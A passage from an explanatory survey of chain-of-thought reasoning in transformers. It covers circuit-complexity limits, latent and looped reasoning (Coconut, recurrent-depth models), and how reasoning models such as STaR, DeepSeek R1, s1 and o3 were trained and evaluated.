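| Proportional to *n* | 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading of the input, including the cup problem |
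| Proportional to *n*² | 1,000,000 | Also whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Varies | Exactly the class P, meaning every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some fixed power of *n* |

Merrill and Sabharwal's limit for a logarithmic number of steps was slightly looser than TC0, and Li and colleagues tightened it. They argue that a short chain has few possible versions. If a model writes ten tokens and each is a 0 or a 1, there are 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the model would have written. This takes more gates but only slightly more depth. A thousand such tokens have $2^{1000}$ possible versions, which is far too many to check. A logarithmic number of written steps therefore adds nothing to the class of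 solvable problems, and the gain begins somewhere between logarithmic and linear growth.

### Training small networks on permutations

These theorems describe what a transformer could do with well-chosen weights. To see what transformers learn in practice, Li and colleagues trained small ones from scratch on four tasks. One was a harder version of the cup problem, in which each move could rearrange all five items. They varied the number of layers and trained each network for up to a million steps, with 64 new examples per step.

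They trained the networks in three ways. One group learned to give only the answer. Another learned to write the order after each move and read it back before continuing. The third also learned to predict every intermediate order, but only as an output at the corresponding place in the input, so it could never read one back. This third group served as a control, because worked steps give a network extra information during training, which might have explained the improvement.

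It didn't explain the improvement on permutations. Without a chain to read back, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from random guessing among five numbers. Only the networks that wrote and reread the steps solved the task well, and they needed few layers. They also faced a stricter standard, since a case counted as correct only if the network predicted every token of the chain. Two other tasks that seem to require serial work, repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit gate by gate, showed the same pattern. On the fourth task, adding numbers modulo 7, shallow networks without a chain did well at moderate lengths, which fits the theory because modular addition is in TC0.

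These networks learned to write their steps from training data made for the task, without any prompting, and the team trained a separate network for each input length. The experiment is good evidence that reading back intermediate results matters, but it doesn't show whether a prompt is enough to make a model produce useful ones.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) examines the same limit by removing the content of a trained transformer's chain and testing what the model can still do. In one forward pass, information can move through no more steps than the model has layers. Models without their chain fell to the predicted ceiling once the input was too large for their depth. Open-weight reasoning models given this kind of problem in ordinary words also dropped back to the baseline without their chain. When they kept only the first part of the chain, their accuracy depended on how often that part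 already contained the answer.

### When written steps help language models

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length before answering. Each model answered the same questions twice, once when it was told to answer directly and once when it was told to reason in steps. Direct answers were limited to 32 tokens on most tests, 64 on the MATH set and 256 for code, while reasoned answers were limited to 2,048. The study used 800 questions from each test except HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first direct and then with steps.

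| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition math) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

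Writing out steps added 54 to 68 percentage points in math and at most 4.6 on the two tests that mainly require knowledge. Kurtulush had preregistered the hypotheses after seeing only one model's overall scores on two of the tests. The prediction that reasoning in steps would lower MMLU scores was wrong. The one large loss came when the smallest model wrote code, and Kurtulush treats it as unexplained.

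Written reasoning also helped more on problems with more steps. When the largest model answered GSM8K questions directly, it got 54.2% of the one-step problems right but only 18.0% of those with four to six steps. With written reasoning, the figures were 97.9% and 91.5%. Only 14 problems had seven steps or more, too few to say much about. A similar breakdown for HumanEval is hard to use because direct answers score no higher than 28.6% at any depth, which doesn't fit the overall score of 62.2%.

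Kurtulush repeated the math test with changed names and numbers, because memorized answers might have distorted the comparison. The advantage of written steps stayed between 60 and 65 points. The study can't separate the benefit of storing intermediate results from the benefit of extra computation, because a model that writes more tokens also runs more forward passes. The link to complexity theory is also weak, because Kurtulush assigned whole benchmarks to complexity classes by rough judgment, and a second rater, an AI model, often disagreed about the kind of computation that individual questions required. The theorems are also about problems that grow without limit, while a school problem has only two to eight steps. The results show that these models have difficulty doing serial work in one pass, but they don't show that TC0 is the reason.

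### What the theorems leave open

The cup argument depends on TC0 and NC1 being different classes, which nobody has proved. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even P, which is thought to be much larger, might equal TC0. If so, some transformer of fixed depth could solve everything in P without writing any steps, and the table above would need only one row.

Two results don't depend on such conjectures. One is the AC0 limit for transformers whose numbers have a constant number of bits. AC0 is provably smaller than the class of problems those transformers can solve with a chain, and real models use a fixed number of bits. Even so, Li and colleagues' 16-bit networks learned to tell odd from even on the inputs tested, which no AC0 circuit family can do for inputs of every length. Those inputs were too short for the limit to matter.

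The other result comes from Chen, Peng and Wu, in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024). They proved that for a transformer with $L$ layers to apply $L$ functions in sequence, each to the result of the last, it needs vectors whose length grows as a power of the input length. The paper identifies three ways around limits of this kind. Adding one layer makes this task exponentially easier, letting positions look ahead as well as back does the same for a second task, and chain of thought does the same for a third. Chain of thought thus removes the same sort of obstacle as the other two changes, but without altering the network.

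But no real model is close to this limit. Kurtulush calculated that for Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the theorem guarantees failure only for prompts of about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens. The test questions had between a few hundred and about a thousand tokens.

The theorems on what steps add have a different weakness. They show only that suitable weights exist. Li and colleagues' theorem allows a different transformer for every input length, with the circuit's wiring stored in the vectors that encode position. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified form of attention and small changes to how the layers normalize their inputs and which positions they can see. Neither proof establishes that training would find such weights. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that rewarding only correct final answers during training can produce step-by-step solutions, but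 only with the right data.

Some problems may also require chains too long to be practical. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves minimum chain lengths for several problems. These bounds are worst-case and apply to a simplified transformer whose attention picks out a single position. The paper leaves open whether a more realistic model could learn much shorter chains. If not, it suggests, tools or better architectures may be unavoidable even for many problems inside TC0. New architectures would then be more efficient on those problems, even though transformers could also solve them in principle.

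A prompt's effect also depends on the model's weights. In theory, suitable weights could let a transformer imitate a universal Turing machine, which runs any program it reads from its tape, and the prompt could then supply the program. But trained language models are not known to have such weights, and writing out steps made the smallest models in the 2022 experiment less accurate. The second writer in the debate was right on this point, since written steps help only if the model's weights let it carry out each one.

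### Is the loop part of the architecture?

The extra power comes from the loop that feeds each new token back into the network. Transformers have generated text this way since 2017, five years before the chain-of-thought experiment. Merrill and Sabharwal compare each written token to "a kind of recurrent state", so the loop restores some of the step-by-step processing that was lost when transformers replaced recurrent networks.

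Whether chain of thought lifts a limit depends on what "the architecture" includes. If it means only the network, the architecture stays within TC0 whatever the prompt. The network and loop together can compute more, so something outside the network has lifted the limit. In that case, the claim that only a new architecture can lift the limit is false, and the first writer's "half-step" fairly describes the combined system.

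If "architecture" means the network together with its loop, transformers never had this limit. Any model that could write a long answer already had the extra power, even when people asked it for a single word. Chain-of-thought prompting made models use this power, so under this definition the second writer was right that it lifted no fundamental constraint. Kolaitis and Sengupta lean toward this wider definition, listing chain of thought as a characteristic of a transformer, alongside the type of attention.

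The wider definition is better for predicting what a product can do, since people use language models with the loop running. The narrower one is better for finding out which change caused an improvement, because the same network can run with or without a long loop. Kurtulush's experiment changed only the instruction and the maximum answer length, and kept the weights and layers the same. With a cap of one token, none of the three models could have written out steps, however good the prompt.

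Models such as BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole text and classifies it, don't normally have this loop. No prompt could give such a model a place to write its intermediate results, so someone would have to add the loop first. Adding it is a difference in kind because the amount of serial computation, previously fixed, can then grow with the problem. Once the loop is there, asking for a longer chain changes only how many times it runs. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore treat the number of steps as a resource like time or memory, and a prompt is one of several ways to make a model use more steps.

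## Reasoning in text compared with reasoning in hidden states

A chain of thought carries intermediate results from one forward pass to the next as tokens. Some newer designs carry them as vectors instead, and researchers call these unwritten steps latent thought. Anyone can ask for a written chain with a prompt, but latent thought requires changing the network or the loop around it and then training the result. Because the two methods serve much the same purpose, comparing them is a good test of whether prompting and architecture lie on a continuum.

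### How Coconut feeds back a hidden state

An ordinary forward pass ends with a vector $h_t$ at the final position, but only the token chosen from it reaches the next pass, so most of the information in $h_t$ is lost. With the original transformer's vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 15 bits of information, while a vector of 512 16-bit numbers holds 8,192 bits.

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips the token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, used it as follows:

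1. The network reads the question and a marker that opens the hidden mode.
2. The last layer's vector at the marker becomes the input at the next position.
3. The network runs again, with attention to the question and to the earlier hidden steps, and its new final vector becomes the input after that.
4. After a set number of passes, a second marker closes the hidden mode and the model writes the rest as text.

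If $e(x)$ is the vector for token $x$, and $x_i$ is the opening marker, the input after two hidden steps is

$$[e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_i),\ h_i,\ h_{i+1}]$$

The layers stay the same, but the model has to learn to use these vectors. The team started with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained it on worked solutions. They then replaced the first written step with hidden steps, then the first two, and so on until no written reasoning remained. During training, they scored only the remaining text and put no direct constraint on the hidden vectors.

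The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and ProsQA. ProsQA is a set of logic puzzles in which the model must find a path through statements linking made-up concepts such as "grimpus" and "rorpus".

| How the team trained GPT-2 | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| To give only the answer | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| To write a chain of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, with blank tokens instead of hidden states | 24.1 | 96.6 |
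| Same stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Hidden states from the start, without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |

Coconut's large lead over written reasoning on ProsQA is weak evidence for reasoning in hidden states, because models trained in the same stages did nearly as well without feeding hidden states back. Most of the gain came from gradually removing the written steps during training. The GSM8K results are more informative. Feeding back the hidden state scored ten points higher than using blank tokens. Written reasoning still scored highest, but it used 25 tokens per problem, compared with about 8 for Coconut when its hidden steps count as tokens.

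Hao and colleagues also argue that one hidden step can keep several options open, whereas a written token commits the model to one. In one puzzle, they ended the hidden mode early to see which concept the model would name next. After one hidden step, the most likely concept had a probability of only 0.33. After two, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to a concept on a different branch. The model seems to search several paths at once, but the scores of models that did not reason in hidden states leave it unclear how much this helped.

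### How a looped transformer reuses a block of layers

Coconut repeats the whole forward pass, while a looped transformer repeats some of its layers within a single pass. If $B$ is the repeated block and $L$ the number of loops, then

$$h^{(0)} = e(x), \qquad h^{(l+1)} = B\big(h^{(l)}\big) \quad \text{for } l = 0, \ldots, L-1$$

Only $h^{(L)}$ goes on to the step that produces a token. If a four-layer block loops six times, each vector gets 24 layers of processing from four layers of weights.

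Recurrent-depth models use the same idea, usually with separate layers before and after the loop. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) follows the layout of Huginn, an earlier recurrent-depth model. One block runs at the start, two blocks repeat, and one runs at the end. With five repetitions, the network is 12 blocks deep but stores only four.

The two designs also differ in how many vectors they compute at each step. Each hidden step in Coconut adds one new vector to the sequence. When a looped transformer reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each loop revises all 1,000 vectors.

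### Trading written tokens for loops

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that for any ordinary transformer that writes $m$ tokens of reasoning, some looped transformer with only slightly more layers reaches the same result in $m$ loops.

The construction adds $m$ blank positions after the input. The first loop computes the token that the original model would have written first, and attention moves it into the first blank. The second loop uses that token to fill the second blank, and so on. A counter stops each loop from changing any other blank, and the feed-forward layers convert vectors into tokens and back, which the software normally does. The 40 tokens that tracked the five cups in the previous section would become 40 loops. The proof assumes that the original model always picks the most probable token, and the construction needs slightly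 longer vectors as the text grows.

This construction moves the entire chain into hidden states. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, showed in October 2026 how to move any chosen share of it. They simulate a machine whose memory consists of queues. At every step, the machine reads the symbol at the front of each queue and adds a new symbol at the back. An ordinary transformer can simulate this by writing one token per step. In Zhou and Lu's version, each loop carries out one step, and the model writes a token only after $L$ loops. A computation of $\tau$ steps then needs

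$$\left\lceil \frac{\tau}{L} \right\rceil$$

tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a computation of 120 steps, this gives the following.

| Loops per token (*L*) | Tokens written | Unwritten steps between one token and the next | Total runs of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 4 | 30 | 3 | 120 |
| 12 | 10 | 11 | 120 |

Retrieving earlier symbols is the difficult part, because attention in each loop can reach only what that same loop produced at earlier positions. Zhou and Lu therefore choose the queue lengths so that every symbol is retrieved in the same loop that stored it. In a queue of seven symbols, the machine reads each symbol six steps after adding it. With three loops per token, six steps span exactly two tokens, so the symbol is stored and read in the same loop.

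Zhou and Lu describe written and latent reasoning as "two placements of the same general-purpose computation". In their construction, $L$ controls the balance between the two. Increasing $L$ reduces the number of tokens and the length of text that attention has to cover, but the block still runs 120 times, and the total stored data grows no faster than before.

The result depends on several assumptions. The input must already be in the network's stored attention data before generation starts. The paper doesn't show that reading an ordinary prompt would put it there, and leaves out the computation this would take. The written tokens are codes for the machine's state, not words. The loop count can't grow faster than a certain root of the memory the computation uses. With softmax attention, the proof also requires a particular number format in which very small values become exactly zero. Zhou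 and Lu construct the weights themselves. They report no experiment and don't show that training would produce such weights.

They suspect it might not. Ordinary training scores a model on its next token, so at $L = 12$, eleven of every twelve steps would get no direct correction. The Coconut results fit this concern, since the version that skipped the stages and started with hidden steps did slightly worse on GSM8K than a model trained to answer immediately.

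### Adding eight numbers in a tree

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, argue that there is a real difference between reasoning in text and reasoning in hidden states. They represent a computation as a graph whose points are intermediate results, with arrows to each result from the ones it depends on. A written chain of thought can work through the graph one point at a time, so the number of steps it needs is proportional to the number of points. A looped transformer can compute, in each loop, every result whose inputs are ready, so the number of loops it needs is proportional to the length of the longest path through the graph.

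Take the numbers 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 1, 6 and 8, added in pairs.

| Loop | Additions at the same time | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 5, 2 + 7, 4 + 1, 6 + 8 | 8, 9, 5, 14 |
| 2 | 8 + 9, 5 + 14 | 17, 19 |
| 3 | 17 + 19 | 36 |

Three loops are enough to add eight numbers in pairs. A chain that writes one sum per step needs seven steps: 8, 9, 5, 14, 17, 19 and 36. Adding 1,024 numbers the same way takes ten loops or 1,023 written steps.

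These figures describe how each method follows this particular plan, not the minimum it needs. Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so a transformer could in principle do it in a single pass. The five-cup problem is a better candidate for a real gap because it has no known constant-depth method. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single looped layer can combine $n$ swaps in $\log_2 n$ loops, rounded up, by pairing them as in the previous section.

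Xu and Sato generalized this idea in a theorem. Suppose a model gets $(\log n)^k$ rounds for an input of $n$ tokens. With loops, it can solve exactly the problems in the class TC$^k$, which uses circuits of depth proportional to $(\log n)^k$. With the same number of written steps, it can solve only problems in TC$^{k-1}$, because a constant-depth circuit can replace about $\log n$ written steps, as the previous section explained. For example, $\log n$ is 10 for an input of 1,024 tokens. A chain of 100 written steps then splits into ten groups of ten and needs depth proportional to ten, while 100 loops can use depth proportional to 100.

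The theorem gives a strict gap only if TC$^{k-1}$ and TC$^k$ are different classes, which nobody has proved. It also allows a different network for each input length, with vectors that grow long enough to hold all the results computed in parallel. Each loop reprocesses the whole text, so three loops can require more arithmetic than generating seven tokens. Xu and Sato defend comparing loops with tokens as a comparison of waiting time, because producing a single token leaves much of a chip idle.

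They also trained small networks on tasks with a parallel structure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 moves, as in the cup problem | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Deciding whether a path joins two points | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100 |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
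| Finding the fewest edits between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

On the first task, six loops also gave 100%, which matches the theory because $\log_2 64$ is 6. The looped networks needed far fewer rounds for similar accuracy. But with 64 steps, the written chains were at least as accurate as eight loops on three of the four tasks.

### Random guesses and approximate counting

Written reasoning also has an advantage, because the software can choose tokens at random. Consider the formula "(A and B) or (C and D)", where each letter can be true or false. It is true for 7 of the 16 combinations. A formula with 100 letters would have about $10^{30}$ combinations, too many to list. But a model could repeatedly write down a random combination, check it and note the result, then use the share of successes to estimate how many combinations make the formula true. This method takes too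 long when successes are rare, but a cleverer sampling method handles formulas of this type efficiently.

Xu and Sato define latent thought as deterministic, so the same input always produces the same hidden states and the model can't make repeated random guesses. They prove that for some counting problems, a written chain of thought can estimate the answer to within any chosen percentage, with any chosen probability below 1, in a number of steps that grows polynomially with input length. Latent thought can't do this in a polynomial number of loops.

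This proof assumes that some counting problems have a fast randomized approximation but no fast deterministic one. This assumption is shakier than the one about circuit depth, because many complexity theorists expect that every efficient randomized algorithm has an efficient deterministic counterpart. If they are right, this advantage of written reasoning disappears in theory.

Whether a model reasons in text or in hidden states might still matter in practice. Xu and Sato trained networks to generate valid colorings of a graph, each with equal probability. The network that wrote out its reasoning came closer to equal probabilities, while the looped network, which reasoned in hidden states, repeatedly produced colorings from a smaller set.

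### Why both results can be true

Zhou and Lu's result doesn't contradict Xu and Sato's, because the two apply to different computations. Zhou and Lu use a network of fixed size to simulate a machine in which each step depends on the one before. Their construction performs these steps one at a time, so one loop replaces exactly one token. In the first round of the tree, the four additions don't depend on each other, and Xu and Sato allow a network large enough to do them together, so one loop replaces four tokens.

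The simulation proofs are compatible with randomness for a similar reason. Saunshi and colleagues' theorem covers chains in which the model always picks the most probable token, and Zhou and Lu simulate a machine that never makes a random choice, so neither result implies that loops can imitate a chain that depends on chance.

By the earlier test, two techniques differ in kind if one has a property that no amount of the other would supply. Loops don't meet this test on problems without randomness. A written chain can also add the eight numbers in seven steps, and with enough steps it can solve any problem in P. The two differ in how many rounds they need, and the gap can be very large, as with 10 loops against 1,023 steps.

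Random sampling would pass the test if Xu and Sato's assumption is correct. Even then, it would separate random from deterministic computation, not prompts from architectures. A looped language model can also write a chain of thought and choose its tokens at random, so it can have both advantages.

### What trained models have achieved

Most evidence from trained models concerns loops, which Xu and Sato found easier to train than Coconut. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced Coconut on models no larger than Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion weights.

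Saunshi and colleagues compared looped and ordinary language models trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The largest model had 24 layers and about a billion weights. The table gives average scores for questions answered from memory, math word problems, and simple reasoning tasks such as finding $d$ given $a = 1$, $b = 2$, $c = a$ and $d = b$.

| Model | Memory | Math | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
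| 24 layers | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, looped six times | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Looping helped much more with reasoning than with memory. The 12-layer model looped twice did better at math than the 24-layer model, which does the same amount of computation with twice as many layers of weights. The looped model was still worse at recalling facts and at predicting ordinary text. This makes sense if facts take up space in the weights, since looping adds computation but no weights.

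Later projects trained larger looped models, such as Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Huginn's results equal those of a model with 50 billion weights. But the original 2025 paper uses the 50 billion figure to describe how much computation Huginn does when it loops many times, not how well it scores.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights. Both were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and run their layers four times. They matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion weights on a wide range of benchmarks. Four passes through 2.6 billion weights take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion, so Ouro mostly saves on storage for weights. Based on controlled experiments, the paper attributes Ouro's advantage to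 better use of knowledge rather than greater capacity to store it.

Comparisons that control for computation have had mixed results. *Closing the Loop* (2026) trained looped and ordinary models on the same data. With equal computation per answer, a looped model came close to an ordinary one of 3.9 billion weights on reasoning and reading comprehension, using 37% as many weights, although it took 1.4 times as much computation to train. But in *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looped models that use only part of their weights for each token consistently beat ordinary transformers trained with the same amount of computation.

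*Closing the Loop* also describes converting an existing model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, into a looped one through further training. The looped model did better on most benchmarks than an unlooped copy trained on the same additional data. Developers can therefore change the architecture in this way without training from scratch, which makes the change closer in practice to fine-tuning.

More loops don't always help. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes "latent overthinking", in which later loops overwrite correct intermediate results and even undo finished solutions. To address this, Liu adds a connection that learns which earlier results to keep and how much of each update to accept. With it, a network of only 7 million weights solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, and its results kept improving beyond 20,000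 steps. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual pattern puzzles, it scored 13.6% with two attempts per puzzle.

By late 2026, looping had also reached models for everyday use. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) announced a looped model small enough to run on a laptop. The model has 26.4 billion weights, uses 3.4 billion of them for each token, and runs its middle layers three times. It completed 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, more than any other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion weights.

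Thinking Machines also released a research version with an adjustable number of loops, which gives some evidence of a trade between loops and tokens in a trained language model. When the model wrote no reasoning, one pass let it handle tasks that take a person about 16 seconds, and three passes raised that to about 37 seconds. On a test of serial reasoning, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as in training. When it wrote a chain of thought, more loops made the chain shorter, which is consistent with Zhou and Lu's construction. More loops didn't improve its scores on tests of factual knowledge, in line with Saunshi and colleagues' results.

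### Whether frontier models use loops

It is less clear whether any of the strongest models use loops. Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. The report alarmed safety researchers because nobody can read hidden steps as text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was at most twice as deep as in GPT-4. That limit allows a modest amount of looping but doesn't establish that there is any. After the release, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

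In China, 新浪网's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026) linked a looped transformer to GLM-5.4, which the developer Zhipu released on November 23.

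## How step-by-step reasoning moved from prompts into training

Most reasoning models, unlike looped transformers, still write out their steps as text. They learned to do this in training, so chain of thought can come from either prompting or training, despite the supposed line between them.

### From scratchpads to STaR

The technique began in training. Before Wei and colleagues' 2022 prompt, researchers had fine-tuned models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before the answer. For addition, each line held the digits worked out so far and the digit to carry. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that models trained this way learned arithmetic that models trained on answers alone did not. But scratchpads required thousands of worked solutions, written by people or by a program that could already solve the problem. The 2022 prompt needed only eight, though prompting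 usually did worse than fine-tuning on a large set of answers without steps.

STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", used the prompt to produce the training data:

1. The model reads a question after about ten worked examples, then writes its own reasoning and answer.
2. A program discards every solution with a wrong answer.
3. For the questions it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. The program keeps the successful attempts and deletes the hint.
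4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on all the solutions they kept, then repeat the process with the improved model.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples, 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, and 72.5% after STaR. A fine-tuned model 30 times as large scored 73.0%. On addition, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right with prompting alone, but after 16 rounds of STaR it scored 89.5% on sums of up to five digits.

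The third step provides hints because a model that fails a question has no correct solution to learn from. Without hints, the model eventually stopped improving. Zelikman and colleagues also noted that keeping only correct solutions approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts STaR among the precursors of the methods used to train reasoning models.

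### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models widely known in 2024. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning but disclosed little else about the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained the model.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero. It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a transformer with 671 billion weights. This was a base model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training to follow instructions. Each step of the training went as follows:

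1. A program placed each of 32 questions in a fixed template, which stated that the assistant first reasons and then answers.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question.
3. Simple rules scored the answers. A math answer had to match the known result, and code had to pass tests. Answers also earned a reward for using the required format.
4. The program compared the 16 scores for each question and adjusted the weights.

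If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, the comparison gives it an "advantage" of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and leave out the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, within limits on how far the model can change. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question, which is the problem that STaR's hints were meant to solve.

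R1-Zero never saw a worked solution during this training. Over 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million answers, it began to write longer chains of thought, check its work and try other approaches. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised that to 86.7%. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point, so the benefit of training is hard to separate from the benefit of longer answers.

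R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, one of which used about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The table gives scores for AIME, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (how often a judge prefers the model's answers).

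| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| R1, after fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on a broad set of examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

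The extra training stages made R1 much more pleasant to use than R1-Zero, but hardly better at math and slightly worse at science questions. None of them changed the architecture. Training also still relied on a prompt, because from the first step R1-Zero's template included an instruction to reason before answering. DeepSeek expected the same method to work for tool use.

### A thousand examples and the word "Wait"

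In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got long reasoning from much less training. They collected 59,029 questions, had a Google reasoning model write a solution to each, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and involved no reinforcement learning.

They also controlled how long the model reasoned. When it produced the marker that ends its reasoning, software replaced the marker with the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

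| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| The same model with "Wait" inserted | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| A model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the 1,000 examples. A grader found only 53.6% of their solutions correct, which suggests that the model learned a way of working more than particular answers. The effect of "Wait" is less certain. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so the gain from 50.0% to 56.7% is two problems. The gain leveled off after six insertions, and too many could send the model into a repetitive loop. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that adding "Wait" could raise accuracy,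 lower it or leave it the same. The answer hardly changed for most problems.

s1 combines two techniques that make changes in different places. Fine-tuning changed the model's weights, while the harness added "Wait" to the model's answer as the model was writing it.

### Is a reasoning model still a language model?

OpenAI announced o3, a successor to o1, in December 2024. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, had early access to its results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Willison (2024) recounted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that o3 scored 82.8% on 400 public puzzles for $6,677, and 91.5% with about 172 times as much computation. If the price rose in proportion, the second run cost about $1.15 million.

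Chollet described o3 as "deep learning-guided program search", though he said the mechanism was speculation. On this account, each chain of thought is a program written in ordinary language, and o3 searches many possible chains for one that solves the puzzle. A second model probably evaluates the chains, much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, evaluates possible moves. The main evidence was o3's high score on unfamiliar puzzles and the computation it used, which could reach tens of millions of tokens per puzzle. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, wasn't sure that o3, o1 or similar models still counted as language models, because they seemed to do much more than predict the next token.

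Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, replied that reasoning models are ordinary language models. He based this on models with published methods. R1 is a standard transformer that predicts one token at a time, with no separate component for symbolic reasoning. R1-Zero learned to reason without worked solutions, and s1 needed only 1,000 of them, so he concluded that pre-training must already have supplied much of what reasoning requires. He conceded that o1 and o3 were private but thought they were very likely built the same way.

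R1 scored 79.8% on AIME with one chain of thought per answer, compared with o1's 74.4%, so a model can reach o1's level without a separate search program. This is good evidence about how o1 worked, but it doesn't establish how o3 worked, because OpenAI had not disclosed whether o3 used an evaluator or searched through several chains. A single chain can also contain a kind of search, in which R1 tries one approach, abandons it and tries another.

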